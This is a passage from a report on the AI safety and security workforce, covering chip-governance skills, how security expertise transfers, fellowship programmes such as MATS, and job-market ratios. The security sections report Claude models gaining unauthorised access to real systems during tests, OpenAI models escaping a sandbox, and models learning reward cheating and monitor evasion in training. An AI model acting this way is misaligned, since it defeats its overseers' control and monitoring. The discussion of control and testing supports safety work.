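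Even if the design were published, a factory could build something different, so Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing randomly selected chips with the design. Failure-analysis engineers, who use microscopes to find out why chips malfunction, already have many of the necessary skills. But small malicious circuits become harder to find as chips become more complex. Another option is to run the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the answer that at least two of them give.

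These problems explain why so little of this hardware is in use. Petrie and Aarne hoped in 2025 that flexHEG could be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that governance built fully into chips is not yet available for most hardware, although current products can already help protect model weights.

### Skills by task

Firmware engineers and cryptographers probably need the least retraining. Specialists in tamper protection have knowledge that few others could supply, but AI chips would change their work the most.

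| Task | Who does it now | What transfers | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and secure boot | Chip-security and firmware engineers at phone and server companies | Key storage, signed firmware, protection against old versions | How to resist the device's owner and share control of updates among rivals |
| Remote attestation | Cryptographers and cloud-security engineers in confidential computing | Challenges, hashing, signatures, records of keys | How to combine reports from thousands of chips and allow for physical attacks |
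| Location checks | Network engineers and protocol designers | Measurement of delays, estimates of distance | How owners might fake a location, and how to include data centres with no internet connection |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Mechanical and electronic engineers who make payment terminals and hardware security modules | Sensor meshes, seals, erasure of keys | Cooling, repairs, and how to disable a chip as well as erase its keys |
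| Circuit design and verification | Designers and verification engineers at chip companies | Small processors, encryption circuits, formal proofs | How to design for deliberate attacks and audits by outsiders |
| Resistance to side channels | Smart-card designers, testing laboratories, university researchers | Measurement of leaks, circuits that hide them | How to work with chips that use far more power and move far more data |
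| Proof of computation | Cryptographers, compiler engineers, machine-learning engineers | Random checks, precise descriptions of a computation | How developers might disguise a training run or split it up |
| Inspection of finished chips | Failure-analysis engineers at chip manufacturers | Microscopy, comparison of a chip with its design | How to find changes that somebody has tried to hide |

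## Which skills from security research carry over to AI safety?

In AI safety, security specialists can protect a developer's models and computer systems, which is close to what they already do for banks and cloud companies. They can also research how models behave, where their habits of thought are more useful than their technical knowledge.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of the company's main safety goals. It defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and alignment as ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own and that they follow the company's constitution, a document that describes how they should behave.

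### Protecting models and systems

People who write about careers in AI safety often say that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies call for information-security skills. The figure comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, including 645 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Of those 645, 314 (48.7%) had an information-security tag, 39% had a software engineering tag and 37% had a research tag (a posting can have several tags). Only 12% of the board's other postings had the security tag.

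Anthropic accounts for 253 of the 645 postings, but it doesn't distort the result, because its own share was 45.5%.

The figure covers only jobs on 80,000 Hours' board. According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), staff select jobs that could help someone build a career in reducing the largest risks from AI, and decide how to tag them. Most openings for salespeople or product engineers therefore aren't listed, which probably makes security's share of hiring at these companies look larger than it is. Some jobs also appeared more than once, and a single posting may have covered several hires. The board misses many senior jobs too, since employers often don't advertise them.

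Most of the security postings seem to be for protecting systems. Only 52 of the 314 also had a research tag, while 129 had a software-engineering tag. Security engineers who want to study models may therefore find that developers mainly want to hire them to protect those models. At universities, however, 32 of the 45 security postings also had a research tag.

### Staffing and the incidents of 2026

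In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment run by another organisation. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

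Anthropic had already redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, and some researchers had left model training to work on safeguards and security. Fortune (2026) mentions the 150 engineers among the company's responses to the incidents, but their move began about three months before Anthropic found the incidents. The move was also temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, so a count of security staff shouldn't include them.

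Much of the work was ordinary infrastructure security. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. Someone who had done this at a cloud company would have needed to learn little beyond treating the models themselves as possible intruders.

Having more engineers did not guarantee that Anthropic would check the right areas. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The company says its spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

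Both companies have since added monitoring that requires people to respond. OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Staff therefore have to be available to investigate, as they are in a security operations centre.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

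These announcements are good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, considered its security work understaffed. They are weaker evidence of a shortage of specialists, because Anthropic filled the gap with existing employees and didn't say how many had a background in security.

### Threat models and adaptive testing

Security researchers bring three useful habits to the study of models.

Security researchers begin with a threat model. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch a coding model that hides flaws in software. The threat model would specify whether the coding model has information about the monitor, whether it can coordinate with other copies of itself, and how many attempts it gets before somebody shuts it down. A claim that the monitor catches 98% of flaws means little without those details.

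Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher. This assumption is sensible for AI too, since a model may have read a published description of its monitor during training. The developer can still keep some details secret, such as which actions it will check on a given day.

Finally, security researchers test a defence adaptively, which means they study it and then look for an attack that would work against it in particular. People who invent a defence tend to test it against existing attacks, which weren't designed to beat it.

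Research on robustness shows how much difference this makes. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine recently accepted defences against inputs designed to fool image classifiers, and defeated six completely and one partly. Carlini and another group defeated 13 more in 2020. In 2025 he and other colleagues got past 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of those 12 had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

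The two defences that held up in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against a model and train it to withstand them.

AI control applies the same approach to a model that may itself be the attacker. Redwood Research developed AI control for models that only answer questions and is extending it to agents, which take actions over many steps.

Adaptation can also happen without an attacker. During training, a model tends to learn whatever earns a reward, including how to evade a monitor if that increases its reward. When Anthropic added a monitor to some of its training environments, it had to modify the design so that training wouldn't teach the model to evade the monitor. The company had also stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month in the spring, and flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems such as broken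 tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating. Looking for such loopholes is much like looking for flaws in a program, although the reviewer also needs to understand the training.

To find out whether these loopholes matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In Anthropic's own simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic says cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

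Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, would also recognise most of the rules Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to follow. The rules require a written scope, a check of the sandbox before each evaluation, and continuous monitoring that can end a test. A less familiar rule is that evaluators should tell a model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no access, which may have led it to treat real systems as simulated. A human tester who found evidence of a mistake would be more likely to stop and ask.

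### Two careers

Carlini earned his doctorate in computer security under Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley, then spent seven years at Google before moving to Anthropic in 2025. In 2020 he and two colleagues argued that working out a neural network's internal numbers from its answers is a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, and should be studied as one. In his case, both technical methods and general habits carried over from security research.

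Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, moved into safety research at OpenAI. His essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) argues that detecting misbehaviour matters more than preventing it. He cites a former colleague who used to say that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Barak thinks AI safety has focused too much on prevention.

Both men were accomplished researchers and knew a great deal of mathematics before they changed fields. Their careers show that the move is possible, but not how a typical penetration tester or security engineer would fare in research on AI models.

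### What does not carry over

#### A written specification

Cryptographers can define exactly what it means to break a cipher, and engineers who verify a circuit compare it with a written specification. Nobody has an equally precise standard for a language model. Anthropic's constitution is written in ordinary language, and careful readers could disagree about whether an answer complies with it. A security researcher who finds strange behaviour may therefore be unable to say whether it is a flaw.

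#### Failures that happen only sometimes

A programmer can usually reproduce a software bug, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. A language model may answer a question well 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. Retraining it to remove one fault can also change its behaviour elsewhere.

This limits what testing can establish. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks on a chip's work. A model that passes 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Cryptographers would reject a cipher that revealed its key far less often than that.

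The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use, and they may not. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a security exercise that has no legitimate solution.

Engineers who protect whole systems are more used to unreliable parts than cryptographers are, and they compensate by adding layers of protection. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.01%. But if both monitors are language models with similar training, the same trick may fool both, and the second adds much less protection.

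#### Formal proof

Formal verification works on small circuits and some small programs. The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Researchers have also proved narrow properties of small neural networks, such as that slight changes to an image won't alter how the network classifies it. These methods don't yet work on networks as large as frontier models. Even a faster method would need a mathematical statement of what the model should never do.

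Supporters of formal guarantees reply that nobody needs to prove anything about the network itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's proposed actions meet the specification. For example, the AI might propose settings for a power grid, and operators would use them only if the verifier could prove that no line would overload, or that the risk was below a set limit.

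The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the world. Engineers can write useful equations for power grids, but nobody has equations for how a conversation will affect a lonely teenager. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make such models and proofs easier to build. That would help most in engineering and in the software around an AI model, such as its sandbox, and least with general-purpose assistants. People trained in formal verification can therefore contribute, but for now they can't give the same assurance about a language model as they could about a small security chip.

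### What specialists think is most promising

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on importance (how far solving it would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The two average ratings were multiplied to score how promising each topic was.

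The five highest-scoring topics were predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testing for deception and related behaviour, monitoring AI agents, and testing for cyberattack skills. Theoretical topics scored poorly.

The exact order of the topics isn't reliable, though the survey is better evidence for the broad preference for testing and monitoring. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have come third. Respondents also chose which subjects to rate, so they may have favoured their own.

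Security skills are relevant to several of the highest-scoring topics and to a group of topics that respondents considered important but hard to advance. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the survey's descriptions of the topics, not a survey result.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Security skills that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | Intrusion detection, incident response |
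| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | Penetration testing |
| Security of systems with several AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | Threat modelling, protocol analysis |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | Threat modelling, adaptive testing |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | Infrastructure security |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | Secure software development |
| Protection of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | Cryptography, key management |
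| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | Hardware and cloud security |

The low tractability ratings may reflect the small budget in the question rather than a lack of the right skills among security engineers. The question was about $10 million over two years, which would pay for ten people if an engineer costs $500,000 a year. By comparison, Anthropic moved 150 people to security, reliability and privacy in one spring. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for infrastructure security, and smaller grants for evaluations and monitoring.

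A lack of money may also limit work on the more tractable topics. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

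## Do training programmes produce more researchers than employers can absorb?

Training programmes probably produce more researchers than employers can absorb, at least at junior level. In 2026, 2,000 or more people may complete fellowships, and on fairly generous assumptions there is about one post for every three who want one. Employers still struggle to hire, because they want people who need little supervision and most newcomers need a lot.

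### From a first course to a first job

Most people start with an introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, whose participants read about the main risks and lines of research and discuss them in groups. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training nonprofit MATS, recommended such a course in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026. He said a fellow who hasn't taken one may start a project and then realise that she doesn't know how it fits into the field. He also said applications to BlueDot were growing by around 370% a year, a rate he thought could not last.

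People who want technical jobs often go on to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, or to SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time projects. They then apply for a full-time fellowship, such as MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA or one of those run by employers.

MATS is the largest training programme and had trained 446 fellows by January 2026. It now runs three cohorts a year, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the size of a cohort as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and up to $12,000 for computing. The autumn programme lasts 10 weeks and offers $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel.

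Stipends for a summer cohort of 120 would cost $1.8 million, or $15,000 per fellow. The full cost per fellow must be well above that once housing, offices and staff are included, although Kidd says most fellows use far less computing than their budget allows.

Kidd puts the median age of fellows at 27, and says that about 20% have no bachelor's degree and 15% already have a PhD. Around three quarters stay on after the main programme for an extension of six months or sometimes a year. Someone who starts with a course and finishes with an extension could therefore spend well over a year in training before looking for a permanent job.

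Some of the jobs pay very well. Kidd guesses that a junior software engineer at a frontier developer earns about $350,000 a year, and that most posts at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pay more than $300,000. He recalls a salary range of $100,000 to $170,000 for research scientists at FAR.AI, another nonprofit. The autumn stipend at MATS is equivalent to $60,000 a year.

### How many graduates there are for each post

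The number of people who finish fellowships each year is uncertain. One forecast from spring 2026, based on research its author had not yet published, was 2,000 to 2,500 for the year, with acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes.

The field seems to have far fewer openings. McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs in September 2025, so growth of 21% a year would add

604 × 0.21 ≈ 127 posts

That is one new post for every 16 to 20 graduates. MATS alone, with three cohorts of 120, would train 360 people a year.

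The real ratio is less extreme, partly because 127 is a net figure. If 10% of the workforce left each year, replacing them would create another 60 openings.

McAleese's count is also too low, perhaps by half. If the true workforce was 906 FTEs and grew at the same rate, it would gain 190 posts a year, and 10% turnover would open another 91. The total of 281 openings a year would be more than twice the original figure.

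Counts of programme graduates include some people more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay searched LinkedIn for alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found 647. Of these, 12.4% had already done another fellowship, 11.1% did another afterwards, and 21.5% had done more than one. Some programmes seem to lead into others. About 20% of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's. One person listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has a doctorate and had already completed both LASR and MATS. Clay thinks people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the true overlap is probably larger.

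Many fellows also don't look for the kind of post McAleese counted. MATS followed up with 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension, and 18 replied about five months after it ended. According to MATS, 33% were doing independent research and 22% were studying for a PhD. McAleese's count leaves out many people in both groups.

Together, these adjustments bring the number of job-seekers below 1,000:

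| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish a fellowship in 2026 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| After removing the 12.4% who had already done one | 1,750 | 2,190 |
| After removing the 55% who do independent research or a PhD | 790 | 985 |
| Graduates for each of 281 posts | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The last adjustment is the weakest, because its 55% represents only 10 of 18 people. It also undercounts the people who need jobs, since doctoral students will want one in a few years and several of the independent researchers in the MATS follow-up were already looking for permanent jobs. Graduates also compete for the 281 posts with people who never did a fellowship.

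Other evidence suggests more openings. Kidd says that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling. Tripling the 40 safety staff that McAleese lists at Anthropic would add 80 posts and lower the ratio to between two and three graduates per post. Fellowship extensions also reduce competition for now, because most people who reach the job market this year started their fellowships last year or earlier, when the programmes were smaller. This delay only postpones the problem, and only while the programmes keep growing.

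MATS says that 80% of its older alumni work on AI safety. If 80% of the 1,750 to 2,190 graduates forecast for 2026 did the same, at least 1,400 people would join the field in one year, and a workforce of 906 would more than double. No headcount has shown growth close to that. Either the forecast is much too high, or fellowships in general place a smaller share of their graduates in the field than MATS reports.

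The gap is also likely to widen. Kidd estimates that applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70% a year, while the field grows by about 25%.

### What became of past fellows

MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. Kidd described the 80% as having permanent jobs, but added that some are independent researchers who live on grants. A grant may last only a year, and these researchers have to find the next one themselves.

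A 2024 survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes had a similar result. MATS received replies from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. Only one of the 72 reported working on making AI more capable, though MATS later found that two late respondents were too.

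The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. About 56 alumni said they worked on alignment, which is 78% of those who replied. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the 85 worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are usually less willing to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

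MATS said at the time that it was separately tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the 80% figure comes from that tracing, non-response is much less of a problem, although the figure still depends on someone's judgement of what counts as safety work.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies, equal to 28% of the 446 fellows Kidd mentions. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound. Respondents said the programme had helped them by improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), providing professional connections (24) and getting them a reference from their mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. That is true if the last three answers are added together, but improved skills were the most common single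 answer.

#### The missing comparison

Even a perfect record of where alumni work would not show how many of them MATS brought into the field. MATS offered places to 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026, and people who can pass such a selective process would often have entered the field another way. Nobody knows what share would have worked on AI safety anyway, but if it were 60%, and 80% of alumni work in the field, the programme would have added 20 people for every 100 it trained.

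The 2024 survey asked about MATS's influence, but mainly on publications and job applications. Among respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines two quite different answers, and "possibly" is only weak evidence that the programme made a difference. Only 24% said MATS had sped up their publication by a month or more. Of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job, 8% said MATS had made no contribution. These answers help show what fellows value, but not whether somebody would have entered the field without the programme, or whether another qualified person would have taken the same job.

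Kidd has argued that the realistic alternative to MATS is worse than critics assume. Without it, he says, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would still struggle to grow with extra money. That seems a fair description of what would happen if all fellowships closed, but it is less convincing for a single programme, because a rejected applicant can now apply to a dozen others.

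A better test would compare fellows who only just got in with applicants who only just missed out. MATS could do this with its selection data. In summer 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants highly enough to be considered, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If those just above and just below the cut-off were equally likely to work on AI safety three years later, the programme would probably be adding little for people near the cut-off. MATS would have to account for anyone who later got a place from the waiting list or joined another fellowship.

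The 10% who co-founded start-ups have a disproportionate effect on the job market, because new organisations create posts for other people. One alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. However, start-ups often have two or three co-founders, so 40 founders might have started only 15 or 20 organisations.

#### Other programmes and weaker results

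Clay also found that about 80% of the alumni in his dataset were still in AI safety, but he warned that the figure was only a rough guide. He used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of safety work and told a commenter that he was "eyeballing it a bit". He estimated that about 30 of the 647 alumni worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. He could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have returned to ordinary software jobs have less reason to mention it.

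Anthropic reports that more than 40% of its first cohort of fellows later joined the company full time. This figure is more reliable, because an employer knows whom it has hired. But Anthropic can choose fellows it might want to hire, and Kidd thinks it accepts only about 2% of applicants, so other programmes could not expect to match that rate.

The follow-up of MATS's 2024 extension was less encouraging. Of the 18 people who replied, 11 were working full time on AI safety and another four were doing some safety work, but three had no paid position. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had succeeded. It attributed this partly to there being fewer safety jobs than interested researchers. The sample is tiny and nearly two years old, but it is direct evidence of a surplus, and MATS had reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

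### What employers say

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS chose the organisations to cover AI companies, nonprofits, safety start-ups, think tanks, governments and funders. Teichman conducted every interview himself and described the result as a synthesis of his impressions, so the synthesis has no reliable counts of how many people held each view. The governance findings are based on fewer interviews than the technical ones.

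His main finding was that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, and money doesn't solve the shortage in the short term. Organisations therefore look for people who can choose their own research questions, work alone and contribute almost immediately.

Hiring mistakes also do these employers unusual harm. If a new researcher needs twice as much help as expected, her supervisor has to neglect somebody else. Employers therefore trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they respect, more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. This makes it hard for outsiders to get a job, because they need to have already worked with a well-known researcher, which people usually do through a job. Fellowships offer another way to work with one, which is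 probably why so many people apply.

Approval was an obstacle as well as supervision, since some large organisations had the capacity to take more people but could not get the posts approved. Frontier developers also distinguish research from implementation, the work of building safety measures into their products without making the products worse in other respects. They fill many implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, so some of the posts in the comparison above are closed to most fellows.

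The interviews led to six recommendations for training programmes:

- **Observe candidates for longer.** Three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.
- **Offer short work trials.** A four-week trial would let an organisation screen four or five times as many candidates, at the cost of their research output.
- **Standardise mentors' references.** Each mentor would assess the same qualities, such as judgement about research, speed, communication and independence.
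- **Give fellows experience of large codebases.** They would share computing clusters and contribute to the same software, as they would at a company.
- **Place governance fellows in real policy work.** A congressional office or government agency would teach them things that they could not learn from an isolated project.
- **Teach the wider strategic picture.** Fellows would learn about forecasting, the economics of computing, and which research addresses which risks.

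The first two work against each other, as Teichman acknowledges. Standard references may also be less informative than they look. In MATS's records, mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate her highly on all of them, and MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings. An employer who receives five scores might therefore learn little more than whether the mentor liked working with the fellow.

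All six would help employers choose between candidates or would prepare candidates better. None would directly train more supervisors, even though the report identifies a shortage of them as the main constraint.

MATS has a stake in this question, and its report calls fellowships crucial to hiring and ends with an appeal for donations. But the finding about supervisors is not especially flattering to an organisation that trains mostly junior researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* similarly describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, partly because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. The article bases this on conversations with Kidd and other leaders in the field.

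### How supervision limits growth

A shortage of supervisors can hold back a field that has plenty of money and applicants. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors, and a junior takes five years to become senior. The field therefore has places for 300 juniors. If 1,000 people finish fellowships in the first year, 700 of them will not find a supervised post, however good they are.

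After five years, if nobody leaves, the 300 juniors have become senior and the field has 400 senior researchers, who can supervise 1,200 juniors. The number of researchers has quadrupled in five years, which is 32% a year. In general, if each senior researcher supervises k juniors and seniority takes T years, the highest sustainable growth rate is

(1 + k)^(1/T) − 1

| Juniors per senior researcher | 3 years to seniority | 5 years | 8 years |
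|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 59% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 122% | 62% | 35% |

These are upper limits, because some juniors leave and others become excellent researchers who never want to supervise anyone. If each senior researcher trains three juniors, who take five years to become senior, and only half of the juniors become supervisors, the field can grow by 20% a year instead of 32%. That is close to its actual growth, but the match proves nothing, since other plausible numbers would give a very different result.

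In this example, with three juniors per senior researcher and five years to reach seniority, the limit is 32%. Giving each senior researcher a fourth junior would raise it to 38%, while shortening the path to seniority by one year would raise it to 41%. Research managers might make both changes possible by freeing senior researchers to concentrate on the science. Experienced managers from other fields would not need five years of research training first.

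Actual supervision ratios vary widely. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, or about three fellows per mentor. By 2026 the ratio was close to one to one. Mentors don't seem to be scarce. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* reports that 115 people applied to mentor in the summer of 2025, and Kidd later estimated that mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year.

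This is consistent with the interviews because mentoring a fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. A researcher can also mentor someone her own employer has no job for. Fellowships can therefore grow faster than jobs, which is one explanation for the surplus.

The ratio of staff to managers is much higher at frontier developers. Kidd mentions managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people each, and one in Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. Those companies can grow quickly as long as the people they hire need little help. A manager with 18 staff can give each of them at most about two hours in a 40-hour week, so the companies have a reason to hire selectively.

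### Do programmes reject the wrong people?

The shortage of supervisors may explain why so few applicants get in, but programmes and employers may also be bad at recognising talent. If so, the field is losing people who could have worked independently and perhaps soon supervised others.

There is good evidence that selection is imprecise. For the summer of 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 804 reached the final stage, in which mentors reviewed them. To find out how well applications predict success, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from three earlier cohorts with the mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation. (MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher.)

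In three MATS cohorts, applicants who scored high on a timed coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to how well mentors thought they did. The 2026 analysis recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

These findings need some caution because MATS can only compare people it admitted, most of whom were good at coding. Selecting people for a trait can hide how much that trait matters. Height, for example, would predict little about success among professional basketball players, because teams have already chosen tall people. Each cohort in the comparison also had only 55 to 67 fellows. Explaining 25% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which would be quite respectable for any hiring method.

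MATS's selection process also seems better at ruling people out than at choosing between strong candidates. Mentors almost never ranked applicants from the bottom tenth of those who reached the final stage. MATS regards fine distinctions near the top as largely guesswork. The 63 people on the waiting list may therefore have been about as good as many of those who got offers.

Rejected applicants also lose the time they spent applying. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's comparison of several programmes, records spending 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on material for particular mentors. If all 804 people who reached the final stage in summer 2026 had spent that long, they would have spent about 17,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, competing for 126 places. Some of this time isn't wasted, since the same applicant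 reused answers for other fellowships, and Kidd points out that a ten-hour test project can become part of an applicant's portfolio.

The harm selection errors do to the field depends on what limits the number of people accepted. If every supervisor is fully occupied, a mistake gives the place to a slightly weaker candidate, and the number of researchers stays the same. But several fellowships reportedly accept fewer people than they have room for, because too few applicants meet their standard. There, wrongly rejecting an applicant leaves a place empty. If she would have become a supervisor, the field also loses the juniors she would have trained.

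Better selection alone may not achieve much. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it reviewed applications in that period. Keeping good applicants from giving up would probably be cheaper. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, suggests that organisations with similar requirements share parts of their hiring process, and includes template letters that direct people to other opportunities. Many rejected applicants would have reason to try again. At MATS, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they are more likely to get through the early stages.

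## Can experienced people be brought in from other fields?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organization had raised substantial funding but struggled to hire enough researchers.

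Other fields have plenty of experienced people, and some can move into AI safety. The quickest ways to recruit them mostly bring in people who can carry out projects someone else has designed. Research leads are harder to find, even at the salaries METR pays.

### What pay can and cannot do

METR's advertisements confirm the pay. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offers $285,548 to $503,116 for a post in Berkeley. It was still on a job board three months after METR posted it, but this is only weak evidence that the post was hard to fill, since an employer may use one advertisement to hire several people. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000 but says METR might pay much more for exceptional researchers.

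Money doesn't seem to be the constraint. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Ignoring computing and other costs, that is enough to pay all 35 employees the top advertised salary for four years.

METR has still grown about as fast as the rest of the field. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported 20 employees in March 2024, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported about 30 in April 2026. Growing from 20 to 35 in a little over two years works out to about 27% a year. Barnes complains that the work has grown faster. She said she would ideally make the team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview. One of her researchers said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally.

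In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees to assess its risks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant who thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer. But six people were already about a sixth of METR's staff that summer, and placing six at each of four developers would take 24.

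METR says on its careers page that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies. However, it can't offer shares, which may be worth a great deal to someone at a fast-growing company. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more AI company staff might join anyway if there were a clear system of regulation.

Some researchers already move for reasons other than pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026 to join METR. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wanted to inform the public about AI risks from outside the companies. His move gives METR another experienced researcher and may improve outside scrutiny, but it doesn't add anyone to the field.

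Whether METR's other recruits came from outside the field depends on what counts as outside. In an online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic named 14 people at METR who had been around the AI safety community for years, including as doctoral students, summer fellows or grantmakers. The METR employee agreed that a few of them should be added to the count but pointed out that most had never held a full-time technical safety job. METR has therefore added to the headcount without recruiting many people from unrelated careers.

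High pay probably helps most with people who already want to do the work but can't afford a large cut in salary. It can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to choose a research question. If several safety organisations raise their offers to the same 100 candidates, they will mainly change which organisation each candidate joins.

### Hiring consultancies

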